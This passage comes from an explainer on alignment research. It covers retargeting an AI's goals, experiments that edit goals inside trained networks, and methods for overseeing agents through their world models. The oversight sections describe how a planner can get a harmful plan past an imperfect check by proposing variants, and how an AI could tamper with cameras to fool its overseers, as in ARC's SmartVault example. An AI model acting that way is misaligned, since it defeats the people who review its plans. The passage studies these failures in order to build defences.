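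A different critic attacked step 3, arguing that a mind's values are spread across many habits, principles and drives, with no single place that holds the final goal. Giving a mind precise new values might then be about as hard as writing a new mind from scratch. Shah and Wentworth had disagreed about this in 2022, when Shah asked whether the method would work on an adult human. Shah expected it to fail, while Wentworth thought it would work, although the result would be quite unlike a normal human. Wentworth cited a man whose job had required him to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad by Christmas and moderate online debates. He argued that someone who can plan for such varied goals must contain a search that accepts new ones.

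The critic of *The Plan* accepted that people have this ability over short periods. With enough research, it might be possible to edit a person's brain so that they worked on a chosen mathematics problem for ten minutes, then went back to acting on their ordinary values.

A defender of retargeting replied that people can plan as if they had completely different goals, and that these plans are not much worse than their usual ones. An edit that made an AI think this way permanently would already redirect a lot of its planning ability. The defender did not expect the real edit to look like that, but said current alignment techniques do seem to work a little like an endless role-play.

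The critic then imagined an edit meant to keep a person working on one hard problem in number theory while they live alone on an island for 50 years, with plenty of food. Eventually, the person would ask, "why am I working on this?" An edit that prevented such questions would probably damage the person's ability to do mathematics, because solving a hard problem also depends on asking which questions are worth pursuing. After a few hours' thought, the critic became somewhat more optimistic about well-defined research problems, if a large loss of effort was acceptable. Human values looked harder, because the edit would have to keep working however much the AI changed.

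This dispute bears on Wentworth's reply to Shah about the outermost call. The example of the man with the varied job is good evidence for a search that accepts many goals, but much weaker evidence for a single outermost call, because many different drives could be calling his search.

### The procedure on an objective-shaped model

Suppose engineers have solved these problems and found a search process with one outermost goal. Retargeting it can still fail in three ways if a single objective shaped the agent's world model.

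The model may lack the target concept. For example, a model trained only on the value of deliveries may not represent the vase. Step 1 then fails because there is no concept to point the search at.

A subtler version of this failure occurs when the model's concept is too vague. In 2024, a critic of Wentworth's proposal named this the pointer resolution problem. A system represents things only as precisely as its training requires, so a pointer to one of its concepts may have no definite meaning once the system learns more. The critic compared it to an 18th-century altruist who asks whether animals have souls before deciding whether to eat meat. The altruist cares about something real, but "soul" does not pick it out accurately, and there are several ways to translate the question into better concepts.

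Suppose the robot's model has a single variable for whether the objects in the hall are standing, because fallen ones block its way. The owner makes keeping them standing the robot's new goal, and the robot begins to steer around the vase. Later, the model learns to distinguish a vase that is standing from one that is undamaged. If the goal now refers to standing, the robot can knock the vase over, crack it, prop it up again and still meet the goal. A more precise instruction would not have helped, because the original model could not represent the difference.

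To fix this, the critic suggested including the target throughout training, for example in the reward, so that the model would develop more precise concepts for it as it learned. Designers would then need a good specification of the target from the start, and training on a poor one would be risky.

In the second failure, the world model contains the concept but wrongly predicts the results of plans that the agent rarely carried out under its old goal. Tests of MuZero by He and colleagues showed a similar weakness.

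Search makes such errors worse, because it selects the plans with the highest estimated values. Suppose the robot's model correctly values the long route at 0.729 under the new goal. Another 20 plans are unfamiliar, and each has a true value of 0.5. The model's estimates of these plans have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the highest of the 20 estimates will be about 0.5 + 1.87 × 0.2 = 0.87 on average. The search will therefore usually choose an unfamiliar plan, and the robot will get 0.5 because of the model's errors, even though its goal is right and its search is competent.

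The heuristics can also fail while the world model is perfect, as with Stockfish. Suppose the robot plans with A*, each move costs 1, and the new goal adds a cost of 10 for breaking the vase. The short route now costs 12 and the long route costs 4. But the heuristic was trained on deliveries, and after the first move on the long route it estimates that 20 more are needed, when the real number is 3. This mistake never mattered under the old goal, because the short route was always better.

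After one move along the short route, the robot has broken the vase and incurred a cost of 11. The estimated remaining cost is 1, for a total of 12. After one move along the long route, the cost is 1 and the estimated remaining cost is 20, for a total of 21. A* therefore continues along the short route, reaches the office at a cost of 12 and stops without examining the rest of the long route. A heuristic from a relaxed version of the problem could not have caused this error, because its estimate for the rest of the long route would have been at most 3.

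| Failure | Where the fault lies | How engineers could check | What might fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target concept is missing or too vague | World model | Probe for it, with controls | Further training that requires the concept |
| Predictions are wrong for unfamiliar plans | World model | Try some of these plans safely and compare the results with the predictions | More experience of such plans |
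| Heuristics favour the old goal | Search | Search again with neutral heuristics and more computing time | New heuristics, learned or generated for the new goal |

A longer, neutral search can check the heuristics because a better plan that they overlooked would score higher by the model's own predictions. If that search finds no better plan and the agent still behaves badly, something other than the heuristics is at fault.

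A goal-agnostic world model would address the first two failures if it were precise enough and its training covered the relevant behaviour. It would not remove heuristics that favour the old goal, but it would make them easier to replace, because an AI generates new heuristics by relaxing constraints and can only relax those its model contains. If the model does not represent a vase, the search cannot generate a heuristic for keeping the vase intact.

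## Experiments that edit goals inside trained networks

The dispute over retargeting is mostly about AI systems more advanced than any that researchers can yet reverse-engineer, but researchers have tried editing goals in smaller networks. Some changed a network's activations, the numbers it computes for its current input, and had to repeat the change at every step. Others changed the weights, which has a lasting effect.

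If an edit changes what an agent does, the agent may be planning towards a new goal, or the edit may have triggered a behaviour it had already learned. For example, a delivery robot that has practised trips to two offices can switch from one to the other without working out a new route. To interpret an experiment, we need to know whether the agent had already trained on the goal and the steps towards it.

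### Moving the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained by reinforcement learning to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. The mouse always started in the bottom-left corner, and during training the cheese was always near the top-right corner, so heading for that corner usually worked about as well as heading for the cheese. The network learned to do both, depending on the situation.

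The network's layers consist of channels, which are grids of activations laid out like the maze. The researchers found eleven channels that tracked the location of the cheese. In their simplest edit, they chose a square in the maze and raised the matching activation in one of these channels to +5.5. The mouse often went to that square. They also gained some control over the mouse by combining activations from runs of the network on different inputs.

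To measure success, they took the shortest path to a square and calculated

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where p₁ is the probability that the mouse takes the first step of the path, p₂ the probability that it takes the second, and so on. This is a kind of average probability per step. If each of 20 steps has a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.9, although the chance of completing the whole path without a detour is only 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. The score lets researchers compare near and distant squares, but it is not a success rate.

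The edits worked less well for squares far from the mouse's usual path, which runs from the bottom-left corner to the top-right. The score adjusts for path length, so the extra steps needed to reach some squares don't fully explain this. Mini and colleagues describe the network's representations of its goal as "redundant" and "distributed", which helps explain why changing a few channels gave them only partial control. The unedited parts of the network still carried information about the real cheese, and the pull towards the top-right corner remained.

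In effect, the edit kept the old goal of reaching the cheese but changed where the network represented the cheese as being. The mouse may never have taken the resulting route before, so the network wasn't just replaying a stored sequence of moves. But the experiment doesn't show whether the network worked out the route in advance or chose each step from local cues. Also, the channels for the cheese's location can't be used to express a different kind of goal, such as visiting every dead end.

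### Reflexes in a survival game

*Searching for Goals* (2025) describes a more direct attempt, inspired by Wentworth's retargeting proposal. The researchers wanted an agent that might have learned a general planner, so they chose Craftax, whose tasks share skills such as fighting and navigation. The agent was a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with about 5 million weights and no separate world model. It was trained for a billion steps, with rewards for achievements.

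The researchers first looked for a goal in the agent's activations by training probes to predict things like the next achievement the agent would complete or the next item it would gather. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that received only the game's observation. If the agent is standing beside a crafting table with enough wood for a pickaxe, its next step is easy to guess. The probes therefore gave no evidence that the agent stored a goal. The researchers also altered the agent's activations along the directions the probes had learned, but this did not make the agent pursue other goals.

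They had more success editing the weights. They trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps on a different reward, such as one given only for killing cows or only for making torches, with a penalty for large changes to the weights. They then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Replacing between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to earn as much of the new reward as the fully retrained copy.

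Five retraining runs on the same reward, with different random seeds, changed many of the same weights, so these small sets were not arbitrary. The sets for hunting zombies and hunting skeletons overlapped considerably, as expected for tasks that need similar skills. When the researchers transplanted the sets for two goals at once, the agent usually pursued both. The penalty probably exaggerated how concentrated the changes were, since it discouraged changes to most weights.

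*Searching for Goals* interprets the result as evidence of reflexes tied to particular goals. Retraining on coal, for example, may just have strengthened habits that apply when coal is nearby. The researchers found no common set of "goal weights" that they could change to give the agent an arbitrary goal. Most of the new rewards were for things the original agent had already been rewarded for doing once. The others were for placing stone on water or lava, which helps the agent get around.

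The method also requires training the agent on the new goal for 50 million steps before anyone knows which weights to transplant. In that time, the agent can learn how to achieve the goal as well as what the goal is. Wentworth's proposal was supposed to avoid this by giving the target to a search that could work out how to reach it. The study suggests that agents based on language models might do better, since their training text may have taught them about almost any goal people would want to give them.

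### Two tasks that probes could not tell apart

Even if small sets of weights can determine which reward an agent pursues, it may be hard to read a network's goal directly from its weights. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) tested a simple version of this in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks. Both tasks involved separating two clouds of points, but the clouds' positions and spreads differed between tasks. The researchers then used linear and nonlinear probes to predict from the raw weights which task each network had learned. With enough networks for a reliable estimate, both kinds of probe did no better than chance.

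Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the probes failed because many different settings of the weights can implement the same goal. For example, the units in a network's hidden layer can be reordered, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. Ten units have 10! possible orders, or about 3.6 million, and each gives a different list of weights.

The result implies that a standard probe won't necessarily find a label for the task in a network's weights. The information could still have been there, because the weights determine everything a network does, and running the networks on examples from each task would probably have distinguished them. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that their choice of probe might explain the failure. The tasks were also very different from the goals that matter for retargeting, because the networks sorted points and never chose actions or planned.

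The result also doesn't contradict the overlap in the Craftax experiment. All the Craftax copies started from the same trained agent, so a given weight initially had the same role in each copy. Rajcic and Søgaard compared separately trained networks, where weights at the same position can have unrelated roles.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue more broadly that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measurement depends on how the researcher defines the goal. One of their examples is a mouse that searches for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. Likewise, if editing a channel sends a mouse to a chosen square, the edit works whether the channel represents cheese or anything yellow. The difference would appear only in a maze that contained something else yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather study how goal-directed behaviour develops in simulations with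 several agents, but they accept that measures of goals might be useful in practice if researchers are open about their assumptions.

### A planner that researchers can read

The Craftax agent may have had no planner to retarget, but the Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues studied clearly plans. Researchers now understand in unusual detail how a network of the same design does this.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines a network with about 1.3 million weights that learned by trial and error on 10-by-10 boards with four boxes and four targets. It lost 0.1 points for each move and earned 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level. Its three layers run three times before each move. Each layer stores 32 channels between moves, and each channel has one activation per square of the board.

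The researchers inspected all 96 channels and found that 59, which they call path channels, store future moves. Each of the simplest path channels represents one direction. A high activation in a "push right" channel at some square means that when a box reaches that square, the agent will push it right. Some channels store near-term moves and others store later ones, so the network can plan to push two boxes across the same square in different directions at different times.

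When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%.

The network builds its plans with kernels, which are small grids of weights that it applies at every square. As a simplified example, suppose a corridor has squares numbered 1 to 6, with a box on square 1 and its target on square 6. The first kernels detect the box and the target, and switch on "push right" at squares 1 and 5. Other kernels then extend the path forwards from the box to square 2, and backwards from the target to square 4. After another round the two ends meet at square 3, and the plan is complete. Some kernels turn corners, but they have smaller weights, so the path tends to continue straight where it can.

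Obstacles produce negative activations. If there is a wall on square 4, the same kernels that extended the path spread the negative value back from the wall towards the box. This removes the last few steps of the path, and another route can take its place. If two routes for a box remain, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the strongest is left. When the researchers removed the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active.

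Taufeeque and colleagues then edited the path channels to change the agent's moves. Across 10,000 moves, editing the channels for boxes succeeded 86.3% of the time, and editing the channels for the agent's own path succeeded 53.2% of the time. They also made the planner reach further by multiplying the weights of the extension kernels by 1.4, which let the network solve a level of 40 by 40 squares, far larger than any it had trained on.

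These edits affected the network's planning, but its goal was still to put the boxes on the targets. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the network by several of the same researchers, shows how persistent this goal was. The researchers used probes to edit the network's representation of which target it would fill next. The agent's moves changed accordingly in only 4.6% of cases on average, compared with 49.3% when they edited its representation of the boxes' directions. If they imposed a worse plan and then stopped editing, the network usually found a better plan and followed it. They suspect that this happened partly because they had edited only one square and left contradictory information on the others. Even so, if the planner can correct an edit, the edit has changed only the plan and left the goal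 in place.

Knowing how this planner works isn't enough to retarget it, because it doesn't take a goal as an input. The goal is implicit in the kernels that start paths at boxes and targets, and in the signals that stop them there. An engineer could perhaps create a false target by starting a backward path from an ordinary square, much as the maze edit created false cheese. But the planner has no part where an engineer could insert a goal such as leaving the boxes in a certain order.

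The planner also represents only what it needed for its own goal. The kernels encode how a push changes a box's position, which is part of a world model, but they are of little use for predicting anything else. Even the penalty for each move is missing from the path channels. The network tends to choose short routes because their two ends meet sooner, which usually makes a short path the first to be completed. An engineer who wanted to weaken this tendency would find no distance variable to adjust. Taufeeque and colleagues did make the agent take the longer of two routes, but by exploiting the network's tendency to choose whichever path is completed first.

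The researchers describe the network as a mesa-optimiser because it plans internally and its path channels behave somewhat like estimates of value. In the 2024 study, they had looked for a representation of each plan's value without finding one, and concluded with low confidence that the network did not search by comparing complete plans. Whichever description is right, the network lacks the general-purpose search that retargeting requires. Sokoban does not require such a search, because every level has the same goal.

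### Robot policies with instructions

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot. Many have one pathway that processes images and text, and a second, called the action expert, that generates the movements. People can change the robot's goal by typing a different instruction, so the network must contain something that depends on the goal.

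In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) tested whether they could give a model a goal without an instruction. They used five models that other researchers had trained to imitate demonstrations, and tested them on simulated household tasks such as putting an object in a basket. They replaced each instruction with meaningless filler of the same length. Then they took the average difference between the activations from the real instruction and those from the filler, and added it to the model's activations at one layer. A trial succeeded if the model completed the chosen task in a scene where several tasks were possible.

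| Model | Real instruction | Filler only | Filler with edit | Filler with random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 93% | 8% | 75% | 4% |
| SmolVLA | 92% | 0% | 52% | 0% |
| X-VLA | 96% | 2% | 56% | 3% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 91% | 3% | 93% | 10% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 20% | 27% | 20% |

The edit restored the goal in every model except OpenVLA-OFT, which sends images and text through a single pathway. Edits taken from a different task almost never made the model do the chosen task, so the effect depended on the edit's content and not only its size. On π0.5 and SmolVLA, copying in the full activations from the real instruction worked nearly as well as giving the instruction.

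Grant and colleagues computed each edit from runs in which the policy had followed the real instruction in the same scene so, as they point out, the edit restores a goal "the policy already executes". Like the instruction, it selects one of the tasks that the robot has learned. These models may also use little of an instruction's meaning. When the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials.

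In a second experiment, they recorded the action expert's activations during one task and inserted them while the robot was looking at the scene for a different task. With π0.5, the robot's movements resembled the recorded task more than the current one in 99.6% of 1,968 runs. Inserting random activations of the same size did not have this effect. They repeated the experiment on a real robot arm and moved the object used in the recorded task by 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position, where it closed on empty air or picked up a different block.

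Grant and colleagues conclude that the activations encode a movement tied to fixed coordinates. This fits other researchers' finding that such robots often fail when someone moves an object a few centimetres. But the experiment replaced activations in the last two of the expert's 18 layers at every step, which is close to replaying the recorded movements, so it would be surprising if the arm had gone to the object's new position. Without the inserted activations, the same arm did go to the moved object, so the policy normally makes some use of visual input.

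The replay effect was also weaker in other models, at 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5. The GR00T figure fell to 6.7% when the researchers compared the velocity of the robot's hand instead.

### How deep an instruction stays editable

The first of these experiments had no competing instruction to override. In *Editing the Goal*, Perales Valdes and Garg (2026) left the original instruction in place and edited the activations of a single word. They used a version of π0.5 trained on the same set of simulated tasks. In one scene, the robot was instructed to pick up the black bowl on the stove and put it on a plate. The edit was meant to make it pick up a second black bowl, on the wooden cabinet, instead.

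The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. They removed the features most specific to "stove" and added the ones most specific to "wooden cabinet". In the best case, with 16 features for each word, the robot completed the cabinet task in all 20 runs, while a larger set of features worked in only 8. Random features never redirected the robot in that scene. In the reverse direction, from cabinet to stove, 16 features worked in 8 of 20 runs and the larger set worked in all 20. In some scenes with other objects, random features did nearly as well as the chosen ones.

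Simpler edits often worked too. Replacing the word's activations with the other word's redirected the robot in 10 out of 10 runs. Adding a fixed vector, the average difference between the two sets of activations, redirected it in 8 to 10 out of 10 runs when the researchers doubled the vector's size.

They then tested how far into the network an edit could still change the goal. The image-and-text pathway of π0.5 has 18 layers, numbered 0 to 17. Edits to the goal word worked up to layer 6 when the word gave an object's location, but only up to layer 2 when it gave the object's identity. If the researchers also replaced the activations for the camera images, they could still transfer the task at layer 13 in both cases. This suggests the network moves information about the goal from the word to the images as it identifies the object the word refers to.

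Because of these limits, an engineer who edited only the word at layer 10 would see no effect and might wrongly conclude that the goal could no longer be changed. Even the most successful edits were modest. Layer 0 is the first layer after the words enter the network, so an edit there is close to typing a different word. The policy could already do both tasks, and it completed the second in 20 out of 20 runs when given the ordinary instruction.

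The experiment overrode an instruction, which demonstrates control more strongly than restoring a missing one. But it doesn't show that the robot can plan for a goal it has never had. Grant and colleagues describe a result by Li that is more relevant to that question. Li blended the text activations of two tasks in π0, an earlier model than π0.5, and got the robot to chain parts of the two behaviours into a task that neither instruction described. The goal was new, although the robot combined movements it already knew.

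### A test for retargeting

In a convincing demonstration, the edit would give an agent a goal that was absent from its training, and the agent would reach that goal by a plan that was also absent from its training. The goal needs to be new because otherwise the edit may only be selecting a task the agent already knows. Even with a new goal, the edit may be triggering a stored routine that happens to serve it, so the plan needs to be new too.

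Suppose researchers train the delivery robot in many buildings that contain vases, and never reward it for leaving a vase intact. They then edit its goal to include protecting the vase and put it in a new building, where taking the usual route to the office would break the vase. The only safe route combines a service lift and a back staircase, which the robot has used separately but never on the same trip. To pass the test, the robot has to take that route and deliver the parcel.

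The researchers could then move the vase to the back staircase without changing the edit. A robot that is planning to protect the vase should go back to its usual route, while one that has only acquired a preference for lifts and staircases will break the vase. Random edits of the same size, and edits for other goals, should not produce the same behaviour.

The edit could contain the plan as well as the goal if the researchers compute it from recordings of the robot already protecting vases, or find it through millions of steps of practice. They should finalize the edit before the robot enters the new building, and it should specify only what the robot is to achieve.

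If the robot fails, its world model, its planner or the edit could be at fault, so the researchers would have to check separately whether the robot can predict that its usual route will break the vase.

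## Reading an agent's predicted consequences for oversight

Besides explaining a failed edit, checking whether the delivery robot predicts a broken vase can let an overseer stop the robot before it sets off. The overseer doesn't need to change the robot's goal or understand its planner.

The agent proposes a plan, such as taking the short route to the office. The overseer runs the plan through the agent's world model to get an imagined rollout. A decoder, which may be a probe, translates the predicted latent states into terms a person can judge, such as "the vase breaks on the first move". The person approves or rejects the plan, and if they reject it, the planner has to propose another.

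Approval is good evidence of safety only if four conditions hold:

- The latent state contains the fact that the overseer cares about.
- The model correctly predicts how the plan's actions change that fact.
- The decoder reports what the latent state contains, even when the news is bad.
- The planner has not picked the plan because of an error in the model or the decoder.

A value-equivalent model may fail the first condition, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also warn in their survey *Towards Safe World Models*. A model trained to predict observations is more likely to include the vase, but it may still mispredict how the robot's actions will affect it.

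### Errors about the effects of actions

Intervention fidelity is how well a model's predicted effects of actions match their effects in the real environment. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, measured it for several world models, mostly on a task where a simulated cheetah has to run.

The first models came from TD-MPC2, a planning agent for control tasks whose world model learns partly from reward and value. Its developers had released five sizes. Vakalis trained linear probes to read task variables from each model's latent state, ran the model forward on a sequence of actions, and compared the decoded predictions with what happened when the simulated cheetah took the same actions.

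Across five models, the agent tended to earn less reward when the model made larger errors about the task variables (rank correlation −0.90). Errors in predicted reward stayed between 0.03 and 0.09. The largest model had one of the smallest reward errors but the worst errors about the task variables, and the agent's performance with it collapsed. An engineer who checked only that model's reward predictions would have missed the problem.

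Vakalis also ranked the models by how badly their values violated the Bellman relation. This ranking correlated at only 0.30 with the ranking by task-variable errors. When Vakalis counted only the errors that affected value, the two rankings matched exactly, as the theory of value equivalence predicts. But Vakalis tested only five sizes of one agent on one task, which isn't enough to show that the errors caused the poor performance.

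Vakalis then tested LeWorldModel, a self-supervised model that learns from video without any reward. Three separately trained copies had an average error of 0.384 on the task variables, about 46% of the 0.840 error for a TD-MPC2 model trained only on the cheetah task. The gap remained when Vakalis used nonlinear probes, and it grew slightly when he compared only the variables that probes could read well in both models. The two models received different kinds of input, so the lack of a reward may not be the only reason for the gap.

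So far, the evidence favours training without a goal. But an overseer comparing two plans needs to know how their outcomes differ, and a model can get that difference wrong even when it predicts each outcome fairly well. Suppose the cheetah would run at 5.0 metres per second after one action and 5.2 after another, and the model predicts 5.2 and 5.0. Each prediction is off by only about 4%, but the model is wrong about which action makes the cheetah run faster.

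Vakalis therefore designed an audit with three gates:

1. Can a probe read the variable's current value from the latent state in new situations?
2. When the environment has actually carried out the actions, can the same probe detect their effects in the resulting states?
3. Starting from the same state, do the effects that the model imagines match the real ones?

A model's result at the third gate can be interpreted only if the model has passed the first two, because otherwise the probe could be at fault. At the third gate, Vakalis compared the model's prediction with a prediction of no effect and with the probe's reading of the state the environment actually reached.

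For the cheetah, the variable was the speed of its torso after five steps. Vakalis used 96 groups of test situations, each with three starting states and six matched changes to the motor commands. The audit also covered PreJEPA, which predicts the outputs of a frozen image encoder. It included a second task, Finger Spin, where the variable was the speed of a hinge. The table gives R² scores.

| Task and model | Current value | Real effects | Imagined effects |
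|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWorldModel (3 copies) | 0.579 to 0.609 | 0.127 to 0.198 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA (5 copies) | Passed | About 0.390 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| Finger Spin, LeWorldModel (3 copies) | 0.539 to 0.555 | 0.733 to 0.789 | −0.869, 0.287 and 0.367 |

LeWorldModel represented the cheetah's current speed, but its predictions of how actions would change that speed were worse than predicting no change. They scored −3.36 on a scale where predicting no change scores 0, which means their squared error was 4.36 times that of predicting no change. The probe was also fairly weak at detecting real effects on this task, scoring below 0.2, but it still did far better than the model's predictions.

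The model did respond to the actions. Across all its features, the change it predicted pointed in nearly the same direction as the real one, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match. But the part of the predicted change that affected speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. As a hypothetical example, suppose an action changes the latent state by (10, 1), where only the second number affects speed, and the model predicts (10, −2). The cosine similarity is 0.96, but the predicted change in speed has the wrong sign. A general test of prediction quality could therefore give this model a good score.

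None of the PreJEPA copies failed as badly, and they mostly predicted effects close to zero. On Finger Spin, only one of the three LeWorldModel copies did worse than predicting no effect. In all 11 cases, the imagined result was less accurate than the probe's reading of the real one, but any imperfect prediction is likely to fall short of that standard.

The audit doesn't show that training on rewards would have been better. Three newly trained TD-MPC2 models failed the earlier gates, so Vakalis could not interpret their imagined effects. When Vakalis tested all three kinds of model on the same situations, none was consistently better than the others.

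Disagreement among several copies of a model could warn overseers that a prediction is unreliable. Plan2Explore used the same signal to decide where to explore. Among copies of PreJEPA, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with the actual error when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but only 0.027 when they were random. The warning therefore failed for unfamiliar behaviour, where MuZero's predictions were also worst. Adding a measure of how unfamiliar the situation was improved the warnings slightly for PreJEPA, but the same formula made them slightly less accurate for TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel.

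An overseer also has to probe the right part of the model. DreamerV3 represents part of a situation as a probability distribution and then draws a sample from it. Vakalis could read the required variables in all four versions tested only by probing the numbers that define the distribution. Probing the sampled states, which the model uses in its rollouts, did not achieve this, even when Vakalis combined up to 1,024 of them.

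The audit covered only two tasks, with one variable each and predictions five steps ahead, so it can't establish how common these failures are. But it shows that goal-free training isn't enough to make a model's predictions trustworthy. Before relying on the delivery robot's rollouts, an overseer should test whether they correctly predict which actions break a vase, including actions the robot rarely takes.

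### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even if the robot's model passes these tests, the overseer needs a decoder that accurately reports the model's predictions, including when nobody can check the answer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls the problem of building such a decoder eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates how predicted observations can mislead overseers. It imagines a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond using machinery too complicated for people to operate. An AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and a search picks the sequence whose predicted video people would rate best. The search may find a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera. The video then looks perfect, although the diamond is gone. More cameras would help,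 but a sophisticated enough plan might fool those too.

Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must represent the tampering somehow, because it correctly predicts what the camera will show afterwards. This argument depends on how the model was trained. ELK applies when the model has information that the overseer lacks, but a value-equivalent model may lack that information too. Even a model trained on camera images may have no reason to track the vase if the robot turns its camera away before damaging it and no later observation depends on the damage.

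The obvious solution is to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions. Engineers would train it on situations simple enough that people can be sure of the answers, and hope that it stays truthful in harder ones.

At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in training. A direct translator converts the predictor's representation into human terms. For example, if the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and reports whether they are inside the vault. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video. The two give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, so training can't distinguish them. If the people labeling the training data sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces the mistakes.

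When the robot turns its camera away, a direct translator would report a broken vase if the model predicted one. A human simulator would report that the vase was fine, because a person watching the video would have no reason to think otherwise.

ARC studies such proposals as a game in which a "builder" suggests a training method and a "breaker" looks for a case where it fails. Several methods try to supply better training labels:

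| Builder's proposal | Breaker's reply |
|---|---|
| A person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and labels what really happened | The reporter could simulate a more thorough person who considers every trick a human might think of, and still miss tricks that no human would understand |
| AI assistants teach people enough to understand those tricks | Teaching people what the predictor has learned might take far more computation than training the predictor did |
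| A search finds the changes to people's picture of the world that let them predict best | The best picture might have no concept of a diamond |

Christiano and colleagues call the last difficulty an ontology mismatch. Even someone with a perfect copy of the predictor's knowledge could not use it to answer a question about diamonds without working out which parts of it corresponded to a diamond.

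Another approach is to change training so that it favours the direct translator even when both reporters give the same answers. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more when the predictor's latent state changes. A human simulator might give the same answer, that the vase is fine, in every hidden case, whereas a translator's answers would differ. But a reporter could use the latent state as a source of random numbers to choose among explanations a person would find plausible. Its answers would then vary with the latent state without being more truthful.

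None of this shows that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. ARC rejects a method if it fails in any plausible case, however unlikely, because it wants methods that keep working as AI systems become more capable than people. Engineers can test a reporter in simulations where they know the truth but hide it from the camera. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would fail this test, but passing it would not guarantee honest answers about things the engineers themselves don't understand.

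### Plans that exploit the check

A planner can turn rare errors into likely ones. Suppose the overseer's check wrongly approves 1% of plans that break the vase. If the robot proposes one such plan, the chance of approval is 1%. If it keeps proposing different ones until one gets through, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 passes is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The robot can deceive without intending to, because its planner replaces each rejected plan with another until one passes. The SmartVault's search is more dangerous because it scores plans by their predicted human rating, and so looks directly for plans that appear good.

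The planner may also have exploited errors in the world model before the overseer sees the plan, because search favours plans whose outcomes the model overestimates. If the robot chose the short route because its model wrongly predicts that the vase will survive, an overseer who reads the same model will also see an intact vase, even if the decoder reports the prediction accurately.

A second check helps if it makes different mistakes. If it also wrongly approves 1% of vase-breaking plans, independently of the first, the chance that both approve a given vase-breaking plan is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The chance that at least one of 100 such plans passes then falls from 63% to about 1%. But independence is hard to achieve. Wang and colleagues warn that an evaluator which shares data or internal representations with the system it evaluates can fail in the same cases.

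### Guaranteed safe AI

An overseer could instead predict the plan's consequences with a model separate from the agent's. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such approaches with three components. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the model.

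For the delivery robot, the world model might contain a map of the building and the probability that each move knocks over the vase. The specification might allow at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of breakage per trip, and the verifier would have to prove that a plan stays within this limit. The approach avoids ELK's difficulty because nobody needs to interpret the robot's own network.

The separate model needs only enough detail to express the specification and predict whether a plan meets it. Its content therefore depends on what people thought to specify rather than on the agent's goal. If they leave the vase out of the specification, the verifier can approve a plan that breaks it.

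Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building the model by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions about the world left implicit in the AI and its training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings are opaque |
| 2 | Learned causal models that engineers can test against models written by people |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
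| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the proof covers every possible world |

A model like LeWorldModel would be at level 1. Using it as the separate model would remove the dependence on the agent, but Vakalis's findings about its predictions would still apply.

A proof about a model is only as reliable as the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 0.90 for 100 steps but only 0.37 for 1,000.

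People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things a person might do, without estimating how likely each one is, and requiring the plan to be safe in every case. If someone might step into the hall, the robot needs a plan that protects the vase whether or not they do. This makes the model easier to trust, but the verifier may have to reject many plans that would probably have been fine.

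They also require a specification that a plan can fully satisfy. Once the robot's plan meets the 1 in 1,000 limit, a better safety score brings no further benefit, so there is less incentive for the planner to search for errors in the model.

One objection to the whole approach is that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, which would weaken the guarantee without making it false. They also argue that an AI able to reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans would prove that accurate models are possible. Finally, they argue that every other safety method also relies on assumptions about the world, only less openly.

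The argument from capable AI suggests only that an accurate model could exist, perhaps inside an opaque network, but the higher levels require a model that people can check. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that it may not be possible to make a model of human behaviour both highly accurate and interpretable.

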